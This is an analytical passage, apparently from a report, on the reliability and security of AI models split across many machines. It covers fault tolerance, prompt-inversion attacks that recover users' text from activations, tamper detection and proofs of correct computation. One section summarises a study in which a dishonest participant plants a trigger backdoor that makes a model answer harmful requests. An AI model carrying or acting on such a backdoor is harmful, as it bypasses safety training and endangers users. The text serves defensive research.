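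This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. Common protocols such as Paxos and Raft prevent working machines from ever settling on different decisions, and they reach a decision once messages arrive promptly enough. They need a majority of the machines to be working, so a group of five can lose any two. If each machine works 99% of the time, at least three of the five are working 99.999% of the time. Replacing the single coordinator in the earlier example with such a group would remove that weak point.

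Most of what an AI computes does not need this kind of agreement. The parameters of a finished model don't change, so copies in different places stay identical. The devices do have to agree on which version of the model they are running, which device holds which layers, and how much of an answer is finished. A pipeline that fed the output of one version's early layers into another version's late layers could produce nonsense.

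Sites also have to agree on spending limits, permissions and orders to shut down. A site that has lost its connection can't receive an order to stop, so its operator has to decide in advance whether it should keep running or halt.

Training can also tolerate stale data outside asynchronous reinforcement learning. Pluralis let machines join a block of layers with parameters up to five rounds out of date, because a new machine had to download 2.4 gigabytes per layer, which takes four minutes at 80 megabits per second.

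Pluralis also accepted incomplete averages. If one of three machines holding the same layers disappeared while they were averaging their gradients, the other two averaged about two thirds of the numbers and carried on. Some machines averaged with only 10% of their peers. To limit the resulting drift, the machines averaged some of their parameters every five steps. Each block of layers was at a different step, so to save the model, the team had to save all the blocks at the same clock time rather than at the same step.

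### Training through constant failures

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo takes this tolerance much further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) explains the design by analogy with the CAP theorem. Standard training requires consistency, with every chip working from the same parameters, so it has to stop when a chip fails. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the parameters differ for a while so that the other chips can continue.

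Failures are routine in very large clusters. The average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into islands that train separate copies of the model, as in the original DiLoCo, but no island has to wait for the others. The process works like this:

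1. Each island trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program called the syncer.
2. At every step, the syncer collects one of 24 portions of the parameters, so it gets through the whole model every 24 steps.
3. It needs a report from only one island to go ahead, but it allows a short grace period for others to join.
4. It combines the changes, giving more weight to islands that have processed more text, and sends the result back while the islands keep training.
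5. If an island fails, the syncer leaves it out. An island that returns after a long absence copies the parameters from a healthy one and then applies the updates that arrived during the transfer.

The grace period mattered in a test with two generations of chips. The slowest islands ran 18% behind the fastest, and the experimenters added a further 10% variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight islands, the chips spent 84% of their time on useful work. When it waited for only one, that rose to 100%, but the model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text and from 37.6 to 25.7 on images. With the grace period, the figure stayed at 100% and the scores recovered to 55.3 on text and 37.0 on images.

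Douillard and colleagues simulated much larger clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average. This table gives the share of the cluster's time that went into useful training:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, unable to continue without failed chips | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| One cluster, able to continue without them | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
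| 2 islands | 94% | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 islands | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 islands | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

Google DeepMind's announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), compares the 88% for eight islands with the 27% for the least flexible cluster. The 58% in the second row is a fairer baseline, because Google had already described a way to keep training Gemini without the failed chips. That method still pauses the whole cluster for tens of seconds to reorganise it after each failure, while a failure in the island design pauses only one island.

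Dividing the cluster into eight islands cut lost time from 42% to 12% with the same number of chips, even against the fairer baseline. The opposite of premise 4 is true in this case, because dividing the cluster made the chips less dependent on one another.

The benefit would be smaller at today's failure rates. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, or about one per chip every six years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. The flexible single cluster would spend between 80% and 88% of its time on useful work, and eight islands would spend between 96% and 98%.

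The simulation also assumes that chips fail independently, and it does not include failures of the syncer, which is still a central part. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which Douillard and colleagues describe as highly stable. If a failure is too severe for the method to absorb, training can fall back on saved copies of the model.

The team also deliberately caused failures during real training runs, a practice called chaos engineering. Training continued when entire islands failed, and the islands rejoined once they recovered. These runs used thousands of chips rather than millions, so the team imitated the failures of a larger cluster by reducing the text in each training step in proportion to the chips that would have been missing.

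The resulting models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, about the same as the 64.4% from standard training. A gap that small could be chance. There is little reason to think that failures help, yet in one set of experiments with a 5-billion-parameter model, standard training scored 58.7 on images when there were no failures and 59.4 when failures were very frequent.

After further training, the differences were larger, but neither method was better on every test. The model trained through failures scored 18.3 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, compared with 21.4 for the model with standard training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored higher, with 28.7 compared with 23.8. Using 16 islands instead of 8 saved more time but slightly lowered the scores of a small model.

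Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight islands across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as in a single data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronised training. But the team had not arranged the extra bandwidth that conventional training needs, and Douillard and colleagues call the comparison with it "somewhat contrived". A company that bought enough bandwidth, as in Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites, would see a much smaller difference in speed.

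### When a device drops out in mid-answer

During inference, a pipeline can't skip a missing device, because every token has to pass through all the layers. Chen and colleagues cite protection against local power cuts as one reason to spread inference over many machines. But their system, BloomBee, assigns each layer to exactly one machine in the pipeline, so an answer stops if any of those machines disappears.

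Suppose the machine holding layers 21 to 40 goes offline after the first 300 tokens of an answer. The parameters are easy to replace if another machine has the same layers. But the lost machine also held the stored context, the results its layers had calculated for all the earlier tokens in the conversation.

In Petals, the user's computer can rebuild this context from the activations it has saved. It finds another server with the same layers and sends it the activations. The new server processes them together and continues from token 301. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a 1,000-token prompt, the activations total about 21 megabytes and take 3 seconds to send at 60 megabits per second. Near the end of a 50,000-token task, they would total about 820 megabytes and take nearly two minutes to send.

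A system without saved activations can treat the prompt and the unfinished answer as a new prompt. All the layers then have to process the text again, but this is much faster than generating the unfinished answer was. A system can also keep an up-to-date copy of the stored context on a second machine, which allows an almost immediate switch but uses memory on both machines.

All three methods take extra time or hardware, but they don't make the answer worse. If no other machine has the missing layers, the user also has to wait for one to download them.

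The longer an answer takes, the more likely it is to be interrupted. Suppose that each home computer stays online for ten hours at a time on average, and that an answer needs four of them. A one-minute answer has less than a 1% chance of losing a machine. For the 50,000-token task, which takes an hour and 41 minutes on the four-site pipeline, the chance is 49%. It would be 6% if the machines were in one hall and produced 90 tokens per second, even if they dropped out just as often. A slow network therefore needs better recovery methods than a fast one with equally reliable machines.

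## What each new connection lets an outsider read or enter

The spare copies that help a split model survive the loss of a machine also give an attacker more places to look. Premise 5 of the argument generalises this worry: more connections and more owners mean more ways to attack. An attacker may want to read what users type, steal the model or take over a machine. (A dishonest participant can also return false results, which is a different problem, because the remedy is to check the work and not to hide it.)

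### Why counting devices is misleading

A system's attack surface consists of the places where an attacker can get at it. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines it as three sets: the parts of the program that receive data from outside or send data out; the channels, such as network connections, through which outsiders reach those parts; and the stored data, such as files, that both the system and outsiders can use.

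Simply counting these items is misleading, according to Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, because some are much more useful to an attacker than others. They weight each item like this and add up the results:

contribution = damage an attacker could do with it / effort needed to gain access

One email server they measured had three channels. Anyone on the internet could connect to two of them, which counted as 1 each. The third accepted only authenticated users on the same machine, so it counted as a quarter, for a total of 2.25. They also compared two file-transfer programs, one with 107 entry and exit points and the other with 109. The second scored over 20% higher, mainly because more of its entry points were open to people without a proper account.

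The weights are a matter of judgement, and using different ones reversed the ranking of the two file-transfer programs. Manadhata and Wing use the measure only to compare similar systems. They also point out that a large attack surface means attackers can reach a program's flaws more easily and do more damage with them, not that the program has many flaws. A more recent measure, in *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems*, keeps the ratio of damage to effort but adds public records of real flaws.

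Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 machines in one hall and lets outsiders connect to only two front servers. If we measure the attack surface by counting the channels open to outsiders, it is 2. The machines send one another far more data than they exchange with the public, but outsiders can't read or add to this internal traffic.

If ten strangers run the same model on their home computers, each can read whatever arrives at their own machine. All ten of the user's connections then lead to outsiders, so the attack surface is 10. The company's attack surface would rise to 1,000 if a configuration mistake let all its machines accept connections from the internet. The number of machines therefore matters less than who owns them, who can reach them and what an intruder could do there.

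The count leaves out what happens after a break-in. An intruder who gets past the company's front servers may find 1,000 machines that accept one another's instructions, while one on a single stranger's computer starts with only a few layers of the model.

### Why activations do not hide the text

In a volunteer network, the strangers who run the later layers receive activations instead of words. These are thousands of decimals per token that look meaningless to a person, but they must carry enough information about the user's text for the later layers to continue it sensibly. That information could undermine privacy, which *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) lists among the advantages people expect from splitting a model this way.

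The activations identify the text completely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations in a standard language model. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and two prompts could match only through an exact coincidence among them, which has probability zero. Ordinary training does not create such coincidences. Billions of comparisons on six models found no matches. The proof does not cover models that round their numbers, or models in which someone has deliberately given two words identical starting values.

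So an attacker has only one correct answer to find. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently.

### How much a curious participant can read

Two studies from 2025 tested whether an attacker who joins as a participant and does its share of the computing correctly can read other users' prompts.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, assumed that the attacker knows only its own part of the model but can send its own prompts through the network. They tested four small models, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, tested models with 65 to 70 billion parameters and assumed that the attacker knows every parameter. This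 assumption is realistic for volunteer networks, which mostly run models that anyone can download.

| Study | What the attacker has | Model size (parameters) | Share of tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Unlimited test prompts and sample texts like the user's | 0.3 to 3.8 billion | over 90% |
| Luo and colleagues | Unlimited test prompts and sample texts of a different kind | 0.3 to 3.8 billion | 81% to 98% |
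| Luo and colleagues | Few test prompts and no sample texts | 1.2 and 3.8 billion | 87% to almost 100% after the first layer, 13% to 33% after the last |
| Qu and colleagues | All the parameters | 65 billion | 88% after 60 of 80 layers |
| Qu and colleagues | All the parameters except the user's private adjustments | 65 billion | 85% after 60 of 80 layers |
| Fan and Wang | All the parameters | 0.6 to 30 billion | 92% to almost 100% after 5 layers |

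An attacker needs little money. At the prices OpenAI and Google charged in late 2024, the test prompts for the second attacker in the table would have cost between $91 and $183, and the smallest set for the third would have cost less than 10 cents. Luo and colleagues consider 40% of a prompt's tokens enough to work out its main ideas.

Names are harder to recover than ordinary words because they often span several tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. The attacker who recovered 88% of the tokens in airline reviews got 66% of the names and other key terms completely right. That is still a serious leak if the prompt is about somebody's illness.

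Fan and Wang published results for newer models in May 2026. They also retested the earlier methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues' method recovered 98% of the tokens, but Luo and colleagues' recovered only 43%, so the figures above 90% for attackers who know only part of the model may not apply to every model. An attacker who knows the parameters does very well in all the studies. Fan and Wang's method took about seven minutes per prompt on one gaming GPU.

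Running more layers on the user's own device, so that strangers see only later activations, helps little against a well-equipped attacker. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) moved the cut in a 32-layer model from the 4th layer to the 16th, and prompt recovery fell only from 85% to 81%. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* after testing models with up to 70 billion parameters. Depth does protect against the third attacker in the table, who has few test prompts and no sample texts.

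### Blurring the activations

A user's device can alter the activations before sending them so that they reveal less, but the later layers need the same information as the attacker. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that activations cannot hold more information about the next token than about the prompt, so a defence that removed everything about the prompt would also remove the information the model needs to predict the next token.

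Adding more random noise gives more protection but does more damage to the model's output. Luo and colleagues tested a noise method that cut recovery to between 5% and 7%, but the model then produced nonsense, such as the same word over and over. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the attacker still recovered 80% of the tokens at a noise level that already made the text much worse. Rounding the activations to 8 bits hardly hindered the attacker. Rounding them to 4 bits hindered the attacker more, but it also badly damaged the text.

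Noorbakhsh and colleagues had more success with privacy adapters, which are small trained modules on the user's device. An adapter compresses the activations into a set of numbers too small to hold all the information. Common words take little space to encode and mostly survive, while rare words, which tend to be the sensitive ones, are more likely to be lost. In one airline review, the attacker recovered the airline's name but not the route.

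The table compares the adapters with noise on a 7-billion-parameter model. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Defence | Legal texts: tokens recovered | Legal texts: perplexity | Airline reviews: tokens recovered | Airline reviews: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 10 | 88% | 33 |
| Slight noise | 89% | 12 | 76% | 46 |
| Heavy noise | 56% | 903 | 17% | 2,537 |
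| Privacy adapters | 51% | 12 | 51% | 90 |

The adapters add 5.6% to 8.4% to the total delay. They work well on legal texts, but on airline reviews they nearly triple the perplexity. Other results in the same paper suggest that 51% understates what an attacker can recover, since an attacker trained separately from the defence recovered 54% of the legal texts and 63% of the reviews. Even 51% exceeds the 40% that Luo and colleagues consider enough to reveal the main ideas.

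A defence can also look better than it is if its designers test it only against the attacker they used to train it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tried a version that added small changes to the activations without squeezing them. The original attacker's success fell to about 50%, but a new attacker recovered over 85%, because the activations still held the information in a form the original attacker had not learned to read.

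Fan and Wang remove the activations that are most useful for reconstructing the prompt. With 70% of them removed, only 18% to 26% of the tokens in the attacker's reconstructions were correct for a very small Qwen model, and 33% to 45% for a small Falcon model, depending on the kind of text. They report that the models' answers got only slightly worse.

As a simpler precaution, Qu and colleagues recommend sharing a model only with trusted people and keeping sensitive information out of prompts on open networks. They told the developers of Petals and LocalAI, another program for shared inference, about the problem 60 days before publishing.

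### Flaws in the software that joins machines

An attacker can read activations without breaking into a machine, because the network sends them to the attacker. The software that connects the machines can also have flaws that let an outsider take control of them.

Several such flaws affected vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers. Two were in its support for Mooncake, an add-on that shares stored context among machines. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-63* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one that let attackers run their own code on the connected machines until version 0.8.0 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* describes another, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity and fixed in version 0.8.5. The vulnerable connections accepted traffic from every network the machine was attached to, a problem similar to the company's configuration mistake described earlier.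 Neither flaw affected installations that did not use the add-on.

A third flaw was in how vLLM's older engine passed data from a main machine to the others. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the developers advised users to keep such machines on a secure network. The newer engine does not have the flaw.

People who link home computers face similar risks. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary hardware, includes a component that lets one computer use another's processor. In 2024, its developers fixed a flaw in this component that let outsiders read parts of the computer's memory. OSV's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024) rates the flaw as medium in severity. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, from the US government's database of flaws, describes a later, worse flaw that let anyone who could connect to the component take over the computer without a password. Version b8492 fixed it. In the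 program's security policy, the developers tell users not to run the component on untrusted networks.

These cases directly support premise 5, because the flaws were in code that a model on a single machine does not need. The flaws are also easier to exploit on a network of strangers, where other participants can already connect, than in a data centre with a well-configured private network, which an attacker would first have to get inside. An advisory describes what an attacker could do and is not evidence that anyone did it. Installing the fixed versions removes these flaws.

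### What encryption can protect, and how much it slows the model

Ordinary encryption, the kind that protects online banking, stops an eavesdropper on the cable from reading the activations. Over long distances it adds almost no delay by comparison. Even if encrypting and decrypting took a tenth of a millisecond per message, the four-site pipeline described earlier would take 122.4 milliseconds per token instead of 122.

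Small delays matter more inside a data centre. By Erdil's formula, if encryption added one microsecond to every hop under tensor parallelism, the top speed of a 70-billion-parameter model would fall from 236 tokens per second to about 155. But the company has less need to encrypt traffic there, because the cables are inside a guarded building.

Encryption in transit doesn't stop a curious participant from reading the activations, because their machine has to decrypt them before it can use them. Secure hardware is meant to prevent this by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the processor, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The user can also check which program is running there.

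This adds some delay, because data has to be encrypted and decrypted whenever it enters or leaves the protected part. The protection is also weakest on strangers' computers, because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware when they had physical access to it, as a volunteer always does. If only some of the layers run inside the protected part, their activations still have to leave it. Dong and colleagues list this among the situations where an untrusted party may get hold of the activations.

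The most thorough solution is to compute on encrypted data. The other machines do their share of the arithmetic without decrypting the activations, so their owners cannot read them. But this method is extremely slow. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 version that needs 14 minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, about 840 times as long as normal. A 500-token answer would take nearly five days, and the 50,000-token task from earlier sections would take 16 months.

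### When splitting makes secrets safer

Splitting can also make a model harder to steal. If each site holds only some of the layers, an attacker has to break into several sites to get the whole model. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any given site in a year, and success at one site does not help at another. The chance of stealing the whole model that year is 10% if it is all at one site, and 0.1^4, or 0.01%, if it is divided among four.

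Splitting the model across four sites can protect the company's model, but it puts users' text at greater risk. Every prompt passes through all four sites, so an attacker can read it by breaking into any one of them. The chance that at least one site is breached is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, compared with 10% for a single site.

Spares weaken the protection against theft. If r sites hold copies of each part, the thief needs only one of them for each part. With n parts and a chance p of breaking into any one site, the chance of getting the whole model is

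(1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

For four parts and a 10% chance per site, this gives:

| Sites holding each part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stealing the whole model | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 10.5% | 18% |

A model split across sites is much harder to steal than one held at a single site if there are two or three copies of each part, but easier to steal if there are eight or more. A network of unreliable home computers needs many spare copies, so it loses much of this protection. Sites that each hold a whole copy, as in DiLoCo, have none of it, and with eight such sites a thief has a 57% chance of getting the model.

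As with breakdowns, these figures depend on the sites being independent. If all four run the same faulty software or accept the same administrator's password, one successful attack may open all of them, and the 0.01% could rise to nearly 10%.

The owners of the machines may be able to copy the model without breaking in. Someone who joins a volunteer network with several computers could collect different layers on each until they have the whole model. Qu and colleagues consider secret models unsuitable for such networks because the participants have to hold the parameters. Theft isn't a concern for a public model, since its parameters are already available. Fan and Wang describe an arrangement that suits a secret model better, in which users' devices run only the first few layers and the company keeps the rest on its own server.

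That arrangement protects the company more than the user, since the server can reconstruct nearly everything the user typed. Splitting keeps a user's text private if all the devices belong to the user or to people the user trusts. Several computers in one home or office can share a model with little loss of speed, as the earlier home network example showed. The text then never has to leave the building, provided nobody outside can connect to the machines.

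## When some of the devices are dishonest

A participant who doesn't read or steal anything can still send back wrong results. The owner of a home computer might save electricity by running a smaller model than agreed, claim payment for training they never did, or try to ruin the model. This is the other half of premise 5.

A network with spare machines can replace one that stops. A machine that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to deal with because the others may rely on those answers. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The puzzle was a model of malfunctioning computer parts, and the term covers both accidental errors and deliberate deception.

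### How many dishonest machines a group can tolerate

Suppose a coordinator tells two sites, A and B, which version of a model to run. A is told to run version 2, but B reports that it was told to run version 1. Either B is lying or the coordinator sent two different orders, and A cannot tell which. If A always obeys the coordinator, a lying B cannot mislead it. But B would follow the same rule, so a lying coordinator could make two honest sites run different versions.

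Lamport and colleagues proved that no procedure solves this problem for three machines if one may be dishonest. In general, tolerating m dishonest machines takes at least 3m + 1 machines, so fewer than a third can be dishonest. The group of five described earlier can lose any two machines to breakdowns but can tolerate only one dishonest machine, and tolerating two would take a group of seven.

Digital signatures remove this limit. B can't forge an order from the coordinator, and two conflicting orders with the coordinator's signature prove that the coordinator lied. Honest machines can then agree no matter how many others are dishonest, as long as they can tell when a message is missing. On the internet, a message that seems missing may just be late, so practical systems usually keep the one-third limit even with signatures.

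The limit is based on the number of machines, not people, so someone who joins with many computers gets many votes. A signature shows who sent a number, but not whether the number is right. The parts of a split AI mostly exchange the results of long calculations, so the network needs a way to check those results.

### Why a median protects copies but not layers

Suppose five sites train separate copies of a model, and each proposes a change to the same parameter. Four honest sites propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a dishonest one proposes 1,000. The average is about 201, which would wreck the parameter. The median, or middle value, is 1.1, and it stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever number the dishonest site proposes. This protection fails if three of the five sites are dishonest.

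The training run for Covenant-72B, the model that strangers helped train over the internet, used a looser version of this idea. Lidin and colleagues scaled the updates relative to the median size, so nobody could dominate the average by sending a huge one. With 17 contributors, each had about 6% of the influence. An update of normal size could still make the model worse, so the run also needed other checks.

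The machines in a pipeline don't produce comparable outputs that could be averaged. Machines that hold the same layers, say 21 to 40, work on different passages of text, so their activations should differ, and their median would not represent any passage.

The error also spreads. The machine with layers 41 to 60 does correct arithmetic on false numbers, so its own output is false and a simple check might blame it. The false activations then distort the gradients that travel back through the pipeline, which spoils the parameters of honest machines. (Machines that hold the same layers do average their gradients with one another, and medians can protect that step.)

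### Catching tampering in a pipeline

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, describe a way to check a pipeline without repeating its work. The researchers are from Pluralis, which needs such a method for its own training runs. SENTINEL works like this:

1. All messages between one block of layers and the next pass through a trusted checker.
2. The checker keeps a running average of the activations. At each step, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the mean of the latest messages. It keeps a similar average for gradients.
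3. It measures how far each message is from the running average in four different ways. The thresholds depend on how much normal messages have varied recently, and they adjust to keep false alarms rare.
4. A worker whose message is 100 times over a threshold gets an immediate ban. Smaller violations count as strikes, and five strikes lead to a ban. A long run of clean steps removes a strike.
5. The checker warns those further along the pipeline, so that they don't blame honest machines for an error they received.

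The running average serves only as a standard for plausible activations. It doesn't replace honest workers' activations, so the passages can still differ.

The main experiments trained a 600-million-parameter model on 128 workers, with eight at each of 16 stages. Two of the eight at each stage were dishonest. When the dishonest workers sent only zeros and nobody checked, the model's loss was 11.76 instead of 3.82. With SENTINEL, the loss was 3.81, and the dishonest workers were banned after six or seven steps on average.

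The researchers report F1 scores above 90% for detection. F1 combines the share of dishonest workers caught with the share of accusations that were correct. Scores were lower in harder tests, falling to 87% to 90% when three of every eight workers were dishonest and used a mixture of methods. For a model with 4 billion parameters on 176 workers, the largest tested, the score was about 80%. In that run, SENTINEL caught 69% of the dishonest workers, and the final loss was about 1% higher than without an attack.

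Four kinds of tampering with gradients were never detected and raised the loss by 2% to 4.5%. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too subtle to detect do little harm, and the resulting losses are far below 11.76. But the increases are larger than the 1.1% penalty for training eight separate copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, which Epoch AI equated with needing 1.5 times as much computing. The comparison is rough because the runs with tampering lasted only 5,000 steps.

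Honest workers can also be falsely flagged. In one test of SENTINEL with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were dishonest. Dishonest workers made up the same share of all workers, so SENTINEL's flags were no more accurate than random selection.

### What SENTINEL takes for granted

The checkers and the machines with the first and last layers have to be trustworthy. All workers also have to be honest for an initial period of training, so that the running averages start from good data. Detection gets worse if more than about 60% of the dishonest workers act together.

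Honest workers must be a majority at every stage, which is harder to arrange than a majority overall. If each worker has a 25% chance of being dishonest, a stage with eight workers has an 11% chance of lacking an honest majority. With 16 such stages, the chance that at least one lacks an honest majority is 86%. With 32 workers per stage, that chance falls to 3%. The experimenters fixed the number of dishonest workers at each stage, so the tests don't show what would happen if strangers were assigned at random.

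The trusted checkers are cheap because they don't run the model. At the rental prices in the paper, the 32 checkers used in one test would cost about 3% as much as its 128 workers. They are also easy to add to a network like SWARM, where central machines already relay all the messages. The newer Pluralis design, in which participants send activations directly to one another, has no obvious place for them.

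### Behaviour that stays hidden

An attacker who wants to change what a model does without ruining it has a reason to keep the loss low. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) tested whether one participant in a pipeline could plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the user's text contains a secret trigger.

In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests was trained further on conversations about finance. Four participants each held four of its 16 layers. The dishonest participant held the second block of four layers, so it saw neither the users' words nor the model's answers.

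After training, the model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. With the same training but no attack, it answered about 20%, because training on finance had weakened its refusals. The attack barely affected how well the model learned the finance task, so someone watching the loss would have seen nothing wrong.

After the researchers gave the model additional safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. The same training removed a cruder version of the attack, so safety training can remove some backdoors but isn't reliable.

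The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the attacker knew in advance which layers it would hold. No other machine held those layers. If several had held them and combined their parameters, the honest machines might have diluted the attacker's change. Ersoy and colleagues did not test this or any method of detection, and the SENTINEL paper lists backdoors among the threats its method does not address.

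### Ways to check the work

The most direct check is to give the same job to two participants and compare the results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how to settle a disagreement without repeating the whole job. A referee compares short fingerprints of each participant's progress to find the first training step where they differ, then the first operation within that step. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one participant is honest.

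This requires honest machines to get exactly the same numbers, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip do its additions in the same order. The software made a 1-billion-parameter model about 60% slower. Two participants running it therefore use about 3.2 times as much computing as one unchecked participant running without it.

Spot checks are cheaper. If a checker repeats a random fraction q of the work, the chance of catching someone who submits n false results is

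1 − (1 − q)^n

Checking 5% of the work gives a 92% chance of catching someone who submits 50 false results, but only a 5% chance of catching someone who submits one. Spot checks therefore suit work in which a single false result does little harm. They can also discourage cheating if participants put down a deposit that they lose if caught. When 5% of the work is checked, the deposit has to be worth more than 19 times what a participant gains from one false result. Spot checks, even with deposits, are not enough in a pipeline where a few bad steps can ruin the model.

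Statistical checks look for signs that a worker ran the right model. In TOPLOC, which Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-2, a worker sends a short fingerprint of the model's final activations along with the text. A trusted validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. The validator can process all the tokens together, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that making the fingerprints slows workers by about 1%.

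The comparison allows for small differences between chips. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports no false alarms and no missed cheating in the settings tested, but warns that users might search for unusual prompts that make honest workers fail the check. The fingerprint also doesn't show that the right model chose the tokens, so validators separately check whether the model would plausibly have picked them and whether the answer ended at a plausible point.

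### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof gives the strongest guarantee. The participant produces a file that anyone can check without repeating the work, and it is practically impossible to make a valid file for a false result.

Such proofs were impractically slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. That estimate was too pessimistic because it assumed a separate proof for every token. Newer systems are also much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than the older system.

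Making the proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Anthropic's FlashProve works on a much larger model, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, at about 72 times the normal GPU cost, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

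Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. In Solberg's tests, this version of the 32-billion-parameter model had 8.3% higher perplexity than the original. Two newer models lost less than 2 points on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens at a time and does not cover random choices between likely tokens. Sable covers those choices.

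Sable and FlashProve prove that a whole model ran correctly on one machine. In a pipeline, each participant would have to prove its own layers, and the proofs would have to fit together. A proof also can't show that the model is good. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the proof would still confirm that the model ran correctly.

Proving the training itself is harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs 131 seconds to prove a 512-token sample for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one prover would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, so the method is useful only for spot checks.

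A compromise is to prove only a random sample of one computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the machine sends a fingerprint that fixes all its intermediate numbers, then reveals the few the client asks to see. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the fingerprint took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by the older system. The client would miss a small error in the numbers it didn't ask to see.

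### What checking costs in speed

Checking work leaves less computing power for other tasks. The table gives estimates of how much useful work a network of 1,000 equal machines could do with each method of checking. The methods suit different jobs, and the figures follow from the overheads above.

| Method | Useful output, in machines | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1,000 | Anything |
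| TOPLOC (inference) | about 980 | Differences too small to stand out |
| SENTINEL (pipeline training) | nearly 1,000, plus cheap trusted checkers | Subtle tampering, and probably backdoors |
| Repeating a random 5% | about 950 | Rare false results |
| Doing everything twice, with exactly matching numbers | about 310 | False results that both participants agree on |
| Full proof with Sable (inference) | about 20 | A bad model that runs correctly |

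Security therefore slows the system down, and how much depends on how certain the user wants to be. Statistical checks add less time than most of the delays in earlier sections. Full proofs would slow the system more than distance does, since the four-site pipeline was only 11 times slower than the same chips in one hall.

Most of these checks can run after an answer is delivered, so they reduce total output without delaying each answer. But someone who won't act on an unchecked answer has to wait for the check. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens, which is too long for a deadline of a few minutes, even if the model is fast.

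### How open training runs screen contributors

Covenant-72B relied on Gauntlet, which was first used on a 1.2-billion-parameter model in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). In each round, a validator samples the updates and tests whether each sampled update improves the model's predictions on a small amount of text. It also checks whether the contributor is synchronized with the current model, and keeps a ranking of contributors from round to round.

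The validator gives each contributor its own text to train on, to catch anyone who copies someone else's update. An update that improves the model more on random text than on the assigned text gets a negative score, because the contributor probably didn't train on what it was assigned.

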